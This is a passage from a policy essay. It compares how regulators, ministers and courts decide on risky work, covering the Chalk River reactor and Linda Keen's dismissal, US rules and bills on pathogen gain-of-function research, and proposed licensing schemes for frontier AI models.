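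On 27 December, Lunn wrote to Keen that the affair cast doubt on her "fundamental good judgement" and that he might recommend her removal as president. She replied with eight pages and a 27-page narrative, pointed out that he had not alleged any misconduct, and asked for an independent inquiry. The cabinet dismissed her as president on 15 January 2008, the day before she was due to appear before a parliamentary committee. She stayed on as an ordinary member until September and then resigned. In a letter that CTV News quoted in *Ex-nuclear safety chief resigns from demoted role*, she wrote that officials and applicants would have suspected bias in any decision she made.

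Keen challenged the dismissal in court and lost. In *Linda Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009), the Federal Court of Canada held that she had been president "at pleasure", so the cabinet could remove her without showing fault. The statute protected members of the Commission from dismissal without cause but did not mention the president, and the document appointing her used the words "during Our Pleasure". The cabinet therefore owed her only a warning and a chance to respond, and it had given her both. The judge added that the dismissal would have been plainly unfair if the presidency had carried the same protection as membership. The court did not have to decide whether Keen had been right about the reactor.

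### Who was right?

One reading is that the government punished Keen, the regulator, for enforcing a licence against a state company. The minister responsible for the company asked her for an approval, did not get it, and recommended her removal. Her successor would know what had happened to her. According to openparliament.ca, Keen later told a parliamentary committee that "citizens and parliamentarians should actually be very concerned" about the ruling.

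The other reading is that the regulator looked at one danger and ignored a bigger one. World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator* reports the government's case that Keen knew how important the isotopes were and did not show leadership as the shortage grew. The Commission's job was to prevent unreasonable risk from nuclear activities, and patients who couldn't get scans were arguably outside that job. Parliament could weigh the harm to those patients against the risk of an accident. It overrode the regulator openly and for a short time, and it left the rest of the licence unchanged.

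An outside review commissioned by both organisations criticised them both. Talisman International (2008), in *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades*, found that the licence never specified which upgrades it required. Some of the Commission's own staff had known that the connections were missing and had not told their managers. A chapter of the review on the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's website adds that the staff let the reactor restart on 16 November, when everyone knew about the fault. The two sides couldn't agree on how much risk the missing connections added, and the Commission had no procedure for urgent temporary changes to a licence. With such a procedure, it might have settled the matter in days, without Parliament having to override its decision.

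The restart law is much easier to defend than the dismissal, because it got isotopes to patients. The reactor had been running for a month when the cabinet removed Keen, so her removal could not help patients and could only affect how later presidents behaved.

A team of foreign regulators visited Canada for the International Atomic Energy Agency and reported its findings in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Canada* (2009). The team concluded that the Commission met the international requirements for independence, but noted that the Commission reported through a ministry that also promoted nuclear energy. It listed as a safeguard the rule that the cabinet could remove a member only for misconduct, although Keen had lost the presidency despite that rule.

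### What can a minister add?

Governments claim the final decision because voters can remove them but not a licensing board. Ministers would also have to close schools and find hospital beds if a virus escaped, so it would be odd to give them no say in whether to take the risk. But accountability to voters works badly for rare disasters. A minister who approves a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak will almost certainly leave office without having caused one, even if the approval was foolish.

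Emergencies are a better argument for letting government override the authority. In an epidemic, a vaccine project might justify risks that the authority's ordinary criteria forbid. The authority could handle much of this itself if it had an emergency procedure, as Talisman International recommended for Canada. But it can't weigh matters outside its legal remit, such as a shortage of isotopes or the market for canola. If the legislature keeps that remit narrow, someone else has to be able to consider those matters.

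The government may also have secret intelligence, for example that a foreign weapons programme has recruited someone on the applicant's staff. Members of the authority with security clearance could hear this evidence and act on it, so an override would be needed only if the government refused to share it even with them. Intelligence will usually be a reason to stop a project, but sometimes it will be a reason to start one, such as when a government believes that an enemy is developing a virus and wants to make the same virus to test its defences. An outside opinion is most valuable for secret projects like this, which are part of the reason Miller and Selgelid distrusted government control.

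Opponents of override expect ministers to use it mostly to get favoured projects approved. A state laboratory or a company promising jobs can easily reach a minister, while the people who might catch an escaped virus don't know they are affected. Chalk River fits this account, but the canola bans and the British policy on great apes don't, because in both cases politicians stopped work that a regulator could have allowed. Politicians will probably block unpopular research and push for research the state pays for, though a handful of cases is thin evidence for any general rule. Most work on dangerous pathogens is state-funded, so politicians are more likely to push for it than to block it, at least until an accident makes it unpopular.

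The number of overrides is also a poor measure of ministers' influence. A regulator who expects the minister to reverse a refusal may approve the project instead, so no override is recorded.

### An override in the open

A compromise would allow overrides only if a named person makes them in public, gives reasons and sets an end date. Australia's emergency power is close to this. If there is an actual or imminent threat, such as a disease outbreak, the minister can publish a legal instrument authorising work with a genetically modified organism without a licence. The authorisation lasts up to six months, and the minister can extend it by up to six months at a time only if a majority of the governments in the scheme agree. In 2007, when horse flu reached Australia, the minister used the power to allow a genetically modified vaccine.

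The Australian minister must also have the Regulator's advice that the risks can be managed. In an emergency, the minister can therefore skip the application and the public consultation but not the Regulator's judgement of safety, so the power serves more to speed up the Regulator's decision than to override it.

Canada's restart law also passes most of the test. Parliament debated it, wrote its reasons into the preamble and limited it to 120 days. It fails on responsibility because it left the operator to judge safety.

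Putting a time limit on an override reduces the risk more for a reactor than for research on a virus. Suppose that running a reactor without its emergency power supply carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Limiting this to 120 days would reduce the chance to about 1 in 3,000. But a virologist might need only a few weeks to make a virus more transmissible. The virus and the knowledge of how to make it would remain after her permission expired, so a temporary override of a refusal is in effect permanent for that kind of research.

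Time limits on overrides work when the minister wants to stop a project. A minister who has seen worrying intelligence could suspend a licence for 90 days while the authority reconsiders. If the authority still thought the project safe, the suspension would lapse. The researcher would lose three months, which is unpleasant but seldom disastrous.

Publicity has limits too. When the reasons for an override are secret, the minister can still announce it and show the evidence to a committee with security clearance. A general direction aimed at a single target is harder to deal with. Canadian law lets the cabinet issue only directives "of general application on broad policy matters", and requires it to publish them. The directive of December 2007 did not name Chalk River, but everybody knew which reactor it was about. Applying new directions only to applications that arrive afterwards would be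 a simple protection.

Rules on overrides don't help if the government can get its way by removing the person who decides. The government dismissed Keen publicly, through an order that gave reasons and followed a named minister's recommendation. A statute that regulates overrides therefore also has to protect whoever runs the authority from removal, including removal from the role of president or chair.

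### What can a court do?

Courts can check the authority and the minister in two ways. In a review of legality, the judge asks whether the decision-maker had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable person could reach. If the decision fails any of these tests, the judge usually sends it back to be made again. In a review on the merits, a court or tribunal looks at the evidence afresh and can replace the original decision with its own.

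Courts may be able to check very little when they review the legality of a cabinet decision. The order dismissing Keen stated that the cabinet had "carefully considered" her reply, and the Federal Court of Canada held that it could not inquire into whether this was true. Judges can check more if the statute lists the grounds for an override, because they can then decide whether the minister's reasons match one of them.

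A review on the merits gives the applicant much more, but it requires judges to assess virology. In Australia, if the Regulator refuses a licence, the applicant can ask an administrative tribunal to decide again. Section 30 keeps ministers out of individual licensing decisions but does not stop a tribunal from granting a licence that the Regulator refused. People who object to an approval can challenge only its legality. If the tribunal is no better than the Regulator at telling dangerous projects from safe ones, hearing appeals only against refusals has the same effect as the ministers' random reversals of refusals in the worked example. An appeal to a fresh panel of experts, like the one at the UK embryo authority, seems safer for pandemic research.

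Outsiders who challenge an approval can catch mistakes the applicant has no reason to mention. In 1984 the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin persuaded an American judge to halt an outdoor test of genetically modified bacteria that NIH had approved. An appeals court agreed the following year, because NIH had not properly assessed the effects on the environment. It did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and the test went ahead in 1987. In *The Sustainability Council of New Zealand v The EPA* (2014), a campaign group challenged the regulator's view that certain gene-editing techniques fell outside the law on new organisms. The High Court of New Zealand agreed with the group, so work using those techniques needed approval.

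Such challenges can also be an easy way to hold up research that somebody dislikes, and Rifkin's delayed the scientists by about three years. Countries differ in who may bring a challenge. American federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and a small risk of a pandemic, which everybody shares, might not count. The legislature could allow such cases by naming bodies that may sue on the public's behalf, as Australia's Act does for state governments.

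A challenge is useful only if it comes before the experiment. For the most dangerous projects, the law could require a wait of perhaps 30 days between approval and the start of work, so that a court has time to suspend the licence. The same wait should apply when a minister reverses a refusal.

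## How do US rules and bills on pathogen research answer these questions?

The US government controls dangerous pathogen research mainly through funding. In July 2026 it issued a new funding policy, and a bill in the Senate would handle much of the same research differently. Both set conditions on federal funding, so neither makes it illegal for a company to do the work at its own expense. Laboratories that keep certain listed agents must register under a separate programme, which the policy doesn't change. Funding conditions can still stop research at universities, where virologists who lose federal money usually have to give up the project. Grant reviewers, like a licensing authority, also have to start from some presumption, apply some criteria and answer to somebody.

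### A ban, and a review for doubtful cases

The policy began with Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order paused research that could make a natural pathogen or toxin more dangerous and gave officials 120 days to write new rules, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June 2025, NIH said it would end support for such work by foreign institutions in countries of concern or with weak oversight, and suspend support for other such work, according to a University of Maine notice to its researchers.

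The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 28 July, more than ten months late. The policy, dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", but work that might turn out to fall in that category can be funded after a review. It also bans funding for research in listed foreign countries and for research abroad by listed people or institutions. Other risky projects in countries with poor oversight need a risk assessment.

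The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research has two parts, and a project must meet both. The project must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules)
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
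- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent

The project must also be one that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product.

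In German legal terms, this is a repressive ban with no power to grant exemptions. The virologist who wants to know which mutations would help a dangerous virus spread is seeking one of the seven outcomes, so she would almost certainly get no federal money, however good her laboratory was. There is a quicker review for emergencies and national security, but only for doubtful cases.

### What counts as a substantial risk?

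Earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Cobb (2026) explains in *Washington Update* that the new policy starts from the possible consequences instead. It applies to any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing or spoil food, including bread mould. This addresses the long-standing complaint that lists miss dangers nobody has thought of. The mousepox virus was on no list of dangerous human pathogens, but a strain that killed vaccinated mice would meet the first part of the new definition.

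The drawback is that decisions now depend mostly on the second part, and on a few words about probability. A project falls under the ban if it poses a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, and under review if there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of one. Neither applies if experts would think the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely. Suppose virologists agree that a project has a 5 per cent chance of producing a more transmissible strain. That is certainly not trivial, but the policy gives no way to tell whether it is substantial, and therefore whether the project would be reviewed or denied funding altogether. Federal auditors had criticised the 2017 review for leaving "reasonably anticipated" undefined, and the new policy replaces that phrase with one that is no clearer.

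A footnote to the definition says that some research will help develop medical countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. The policy also says it will not prohibit essential medical products. So a reviewer who interprets the policy generously could allow much research that a strict reviewer would ban.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, makes roughly this complaint. He thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). He was happier with the May 2024 policy that this one replaced. He gave the earlier policy an A minus for clarity but regretted how little the public would learn about risky experiments (Zimmer and Mueller 2024).

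Other critics expect the policy to be read strictly. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said it broadly defines categories of research whose loss would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease.

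NIH's use of the executive order gives the critics some support. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden epidemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly. But NIH chose those projects under the order's wording, and the second part of the new definition could release many of them.

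### The researcher judges first

The lead researcher is the first to apply this definition. Before asking for federal money, she must state in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and her institution must certify her answer. If she thinks the project might qualify, she and a committee at her institution analyse its risks and benefits before she asks for funding. The committee has at least five members with relevant expertise, none of whom may have a conflict of interest. If the agency is interested in funding the project, she and the committee also write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, and the committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan.

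A researcher who breaks the rules can lose her federal grants and be ineligible for new ones in the life sciences for up to five years. The U.S. Government can impose this penalty for deliberately false statements and for failing to "recognize and report" dangerous work that arises unexpectedly. If an ordinary project becomes dangerous in this way, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This is close to the remedy suggested earlier for surprises like mousepox, except that the rule can punish a scientist for not understanding her own results. Gronvall objects in 虎嗅网 that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will show, which is why they run it.

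The size of the penalty should lead researchers to declare projects unnecessarily. Suppose declaring a project delays it by six months, and a researcher who fails to declare one that officials later put in the banned category loses five years of funding. Declaring is the safer choice if the chance of such a ruling is above 1 in 10. A researcher who is 85 per cent sure that officials would not put her project in that category would therefore be safer declaring it or choosing another. Agencies may well be more lenient, since five years is the maximum.

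### How independent is the "independent third party"?

Declared projects go to a single "independent third-party review body" for the whole government. In the *Wall Street Journal*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented it as the end of a system in which funding agencies reviewed the research they funded.

Under the 2017 review, reviewers saw only what an agency chose to send them. The new body can audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous. It must also name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, whereas HHS kept the earlier reviewers' names secret.

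But the body is a third party only to the researcher and, to some extent, the agency funding her. The funding agencies set it up together, and government officials can be members. The policy gives members no fixed terms or protection from dismissal. They make a recommendation to the funding agency, which decides. An agency would find it awkward to fund a project that the body had placed in the banned category, but the policy does not make the body's view binding.

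The reviewers must finish a review within 90 days "to the extent practicable". If they take longer, the researcher waits, because the agency cannot fund the project without their recommendation. The reviewers write their own charter, procedures and criteria. They must publish a yearly report on their recommendations, leaving out sensitive details, but the policy does not require them to publish the criteria.

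It is also unclear what they may approve. The policy's main table allows funding for *potential* dangerous research after review. But the glossary says the plan to reduce risk must ensure that no dangerous research happens, and is not a plan for allowing dangerous "or potential" dangerous research. Read literally, the glossary would rule out the funding that the table allows.

The White House has considerable control over how agencies interpret these rules. The president's office gives final approval to every agency's implementation plan, and his budget office receives researchers' statements on potentially dangerous projects. Neither office has a formal vote on individual projects, but they have little need for one if they can decide what "substantial risk" means before the first application arrives.

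The body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026 if counted from the policy's date or 26 October if counted from its release. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance and another gives them 180, so the latest possible deadline is in January 2027. As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have announced the body, its members or its criteria.

NIH told researchers with suspended grants, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency's own requirements were in place. The suspension has no end date, so it will last as long as officials take to build the system. By contrast, Congress lets researchers who are already working on a drug when it is added to Schedule I continue while the government considers their applications.

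### A board whose decisions bind

The *Risky Research Review Act* would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced the bill in March 2025 with Gary Peters, a Democrat.

| | 2026 policy | Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban on dangerous work, review of doubtful cases | No money for high-risk work unless the board approves it |
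| Pathogens covered | Any harmful biological agent | Named ones, others likely to spread uncontrollably, and any the board adds |
| Question for reviewers | Does the project fall under the ban? | May the agency fund it, given eleven factors? |
| Time limit | 90 days if practicable | 120 days |
| If reviewers are silent | Researcher waits | Researcher waits, except in emergencies |
| Reviewers | Officials and experts, with no fixed terms | Nine people from outside government, with four-year terms |
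| Effect of their decision | Advice to the funding agency | Binds the funding agency |
| Public record | Yearly report on recommendations | Yearly report giving the findings, decision and institution for each project |

The bill doesn't ban any type of experiment. The virologist's project would need approval because the bill lists most types of influenza A, the SARS and MERS families of coronaviruses, Ebola, smallpox and others. But five of the nine members could vote to approve it and set minimum requirements for containment, security and staff checks. ASM's complaint that the policy shuts down whole categories of research would therefore be a weaker objection to the bill.

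The eleven factors include threats to public health, animals and plants, and national security. The board must also consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether a safer method could produce the same benefits. No factor is decisive either way, so a project could do well on all of them and still have no right to approval. In gun law, this is called "may issue". The agency learns of the decision within five days, and congressional committees learn of every refusal, but the bill does not entitle the researcher to reasons.

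The bill's rules for which research needs review are better designed than its criteria for approving that research. A researcher can look up most of the covered pathogens, and the board can add pathogens or kinds of research by majority vote and publication in the Federal Register, without waiting for Congress. The bill also relies on the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which caused a lot of trouble in the 2017 review, but it gives the board the final say on what the definitions mean, so there would at least be a single interpretation.

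The board can call in a life sciences project that the list misses before an agency funds it, so agencies must notify the board 30 days before every life sciences award. The bill defines life sciences research as the study or use of any living organism or virus, which would include a grant to study oak trees. The board can appoint only 25 staff besides its director. If agencies made 10,000 such awards a year, each staff member would have 400 to screen. The board would probably rely on the agencies' checks and on applicants' own statements, which they make under penalty of perjury. The bill punishes only people who knowingly give a false answer, so it gives honest researchers less reason to declare everything.

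### Could the government get round the board?

The bill provides no way to override the board's decisions. An agency head who disagrees with one can only ask the board for a meeting. The board could also review any agency's classified research, which governments often exempt from review. Nobody could join the board within three years of working for the federal government, and at most four members could have worked for the defence, homeland security or energy departments, the intelligence director's office, or the NIH institute that funds most research on infectious disease.

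The president could remove its members only for listed faults or incapacity, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a court might not enforce that limit. He would also have to send Congress the facts and grounds for a removal within ten days and normally publish them. This is a more useful safeguard, because a court that struck down the limit on removal might leave the reporting duty in place.

The board members' terms are a weakness in the bill that would be easy to fix. The president would appoint the first members at almost the same time, so unless some left early, their terms would all end at about the same time, and whoever was president then could replace nearly the whole board. If the nine terms were staggered, replacing a majority would take a little more than two years. Limiting each member to one term would also be safer than allowing two, as the bill does.

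The biggest gap is in the emergency procedure. An agency can ask for a fast decision on research that relates to a public health emergency or "a specific national security concern". If the board has not decided within 15 days, the agency may fund the work temporarily. None of the licensing laws compared earlier treats silence as approval for work this dangerous. As with temporary overrides, the time limit helps little because the virus would still exist after the funding ended.

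The emergency procedure would also still operate if the board had no members. A president who left the seats empty could block ordinary high-risk research, because nobody could approve it. Agencies could still fund projects they called emergencies after 15 days, though they would have to explain each request to Congress. As with tacit approval, the 15-day deadline should stop running when the board lacks a quorum.

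### Who wants an independent board?

Some scientists, as well as politicians, support the idea of an independent agency. When the government issued its 2024 policy, before this bill existed, some researchers were already calling for such an agency to decide on risky experiments, while others warned against rules that would stifle useful work, according to SEJ's *U.S. Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research*.

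Senators from both parties have supported the bill. A Senate committee approved an earlier version 8 to 1 in September 2024, after negotiations between Paul and Peters (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*). The committee's chief clerk recorded a vote of 11 to 2 for the present bill, not counting proxies (Kilbride, 2025, *Business Meeting on July 30, 2025*). Four Democrats supported it, one of them by proxy, and three opposed it: Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin in person, and Andy Kim by proxy.

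The bill has made little progress. According to GovInfo (2025), the government's publications service, the committee sent it to the full Senate without amendment on 17 September 2025. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed it as waiting for floor action in August 2026, and the Senate does not seem to have voted on it since. The House version went to committee on the day it was introduced and appears to have stayed there. Unless both chambers pass the bill by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

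### One tuberculosis project, two systems

Suppose a university researcher wants to learn how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new antibiotic, so that doctors can recognise resistance early and switch drugs. Some of the bacteria in her laboratory will probably become resistant. Her containment is good, and older drugs still work against the strain.

Under the policy, her project meets the first part of the definition, because resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes. It meets the rest only if the work could have serious consequences for society. She might say it couldn't, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors could still treat it. Her university, worried about its other grants, might be less sure and treat the project as potentially dangerous.

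The review body would then have 90 days to advise the agency. If it agreed with her, she could get the grant. If it thought an escape could do serious harm, she would have to redesign the project so that it no longer risked producing such bacteria to have a chance at the grant, and the new project might no longer answer her question. The reviewers would consider the value of catching resistance early only if they applied the footnote about benefits.

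The bill's list does not name tuberculosis. Its general clause covers pathogens "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread", which tuberculosis probably isn't, although it kills more than a million people a year. So she could truthfully say the project was not high-risk. The agency would check her answer and notify the board, and she could have her grant if the board did nothing for 30 days.

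If the board called the project in, she might wait another four months. But the members could decide that the medical benefit justified producing resistant bacteria, and require a more secure laboratory. The review body under the policy can't allow a project for its benefits once it has decided that the project falls under the ban.

The U.S. Senate bill could be stricter than the policy for a different pathogen. Suppose the researcher studied Ebola virus instead, in an experiment with only a remote chance of making it more dangerous. The policy would probably let her proceed without central review, because it excludes results that experts consider highly unlikely. The bill covers any experiment that "may enhance" a listed pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. A cautious agency could decide that this includes hers and send a fairly safe project to the board for up to 120 days.

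Who pays for the research matters more than either definition. If a foundation paid for the tuberculosis work at her university, the policy would not forbid it, but the university would have to assess the work and, if it was potentially dangerous, report it to the university's main federal funder. Under either system, a drug company with no federal money could do the same experiment without asking anyone for permission.

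## How do proposals to license frontier AI answer these questions?

American pathogen policy relies mostly on funding conditions, but these would do little to control frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build these models mostly pay for the work themselves, so the government would need a law that binds everybody. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed one, though several members have written bills. The administration has meanwhile been reviewing models without a licensing law.

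### Clusters, training, release and research

Gregory Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages and says a law could require a licence for any of them. A company first builds or rents a computing cluster, typically with thousands of specialised chips. It then trains the model, which gains its abilities by processing huge amounts of data. Finally, the company deploys the model, either as a service it runs or by publishing it for anyone to download. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

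Licensing only the release of a model would give the authority a finished model to test, but it would miss dangers that arise earlier. Smith points out that a rival country could already have stolen the model from a poorly secured cluster, and it would not apply for a licence. Accidents can also happen before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A company can also use a powerful model internally for months, for example to speed up its own research, without releasing it.

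A training licence comes early enough to deal with both problems, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The authority is in much the same position as reviewers judging a virus that hasn't been made yet. It can sensibly require good security and a testing plan, and judge the model's abilities once they can be measured. Smith wants the model evaluated regularly during training, before deployment, and for as long as it is in use.

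"Release" can also mean either offering a model as a service or publishing it for download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A presumption of approval is therefore easier to defend for a service than for a published model, even if the two are equally capable.

A law could go further and control the research behind the models. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that if chips are the fissile material of the future, then "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science". They discuss letting the government classify such research as secret, which raises much harder legal problems than requiring a licence to release a product.

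### The first proposals

OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing advanced models through an independent oversight body. A few months earlier, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with licensing as one way to enforce them. Under Cole Salvador's 2024 scheme, *Certified Safe*, only the largest projects would need approval, once before training and again before deployment.

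Daniel Carpenter, whose work on capture came up earlier, and Carson Ezell wrote the best-known comparison between AI regulation and drug approval in 2024. They thought a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly. The regulated product is hard to define when different companies train, modify and deploy it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, which may spread well beyond the people who chose to use the product. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that better tests and experience with milder forms of regulation would overcome some of these difficulties.

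Washington then lost interest in regulating AI and, according to CSIS, actively opposed the states' attempts to do so. Hawley and Blumenthal still proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill left the details of permanent licensing to a later plan, which would recommend "licensing requirements" based on the test results, according to the text on congress.wiki. Testing systems first and settling the licensing rules later is reasonable if the technology doesn't advance too far in the meantime.

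### Reviews without a licensing law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software alarmed officials. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. Around the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

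Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Although the current arrangement is called voluntary, a company that sells to the government, or fears it, may well treat a request to wait as an order.

Outsiders can see very little of this. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details of the process were confidential. The Commerce Department's small centre for testing models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its reports, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards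 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The pathogen review of 2017 was also secretive, but it had eight published criteria.

In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, ABC News reports, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

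A voluntary process is awkward for developers as well as for the public. Developers can't check their models against statutory grounds for refusal or enforce a legal deadline, because neither exists. If a company agrees to officials' request to hold a model back, there may be no decision it could challenge in court.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the process a legal basis. As Hashim and colleagues explain, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though the June draft that led to one of them would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

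The *MONITOR Act* is the only one of these proposals that creates a full licensing system. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A company would need approval before it released an advanced model, so the default is refusal. The bill relies on independent verification organisations for testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

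The *FRONTIER Act* prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent verifiers would evaluate companies, and a release could presumably go ahead unless the government used its power to block it. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version with the Republican Jay Obernolte on 23 July, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

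The July text shows how hard it is to write an objective criterion for AI. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of the listed ways, such as by helping someone develop a biological weapon. Anybody could apply the figures after a disaster, but beforehand two evaluators with the same test results might easily disagree about whether the risk is material, a problem virologists also have with transmissibility.

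The *SAFE AI Act* is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal deployment, which a licence for release alone would not cover. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

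As described, the SAFE draft's default is closer to the American rule for drug trials than to a classic licence. A developer whose model has been tested and meets the standards can apparently go ahead unless an official objects. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process, and emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy says companies would get "clear rules", but that will depend mostly on the standards, which officials would write later.

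The draft also goes further than the others towards licensing research. Officials could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing a model, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips. Limiting the growth of capabilities requires agreement on how to measure them, and companies would soon learn which test was used and could tailor their models to it.

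Some campaigners want at least this kind of federal standard-setting. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. The SAFE draft meets that demand, but the revised FRONTIER Act does not. Senate negotiators were also working on another draft, with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this draft would override state AI laws, a step the same groups opposed.

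### Who should do the testing?

Supporters of private verification argue that verifiers can adapt faster than officials. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, said of the July FRONTIER Act that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

Competition could also make verifiers lenient. If developers choose and pay them, a strict verifier will lose customers long before any disaster shows it was right. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims already rest entirely on tests run by the companies or vendors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. A regulator could also assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a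 common fund.

With so few developers, it may be simpler for the government to do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for federal rules, counts roughly five frontier labs. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. However, government evaluators who spend years inside a company may grow sympathetic to it, as regulators' own staff sometimes do. Rotating them between companies would help.

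### A court, an industry body and a ban

Anthropic circulated its own draft confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

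This is the strongest presumption of approval in any of the proposals. It resembles the system the Supreme Court required for film censors in *Freedman*. A judge would protect companies against an official with a grudge. But "imminent" fits AI poorly, because a model might sit on a server for months before somebody used it in an attack. The government would also have to prove its case largely from evidence that the company held, and if the tests were inconclusive, the company could release the model.

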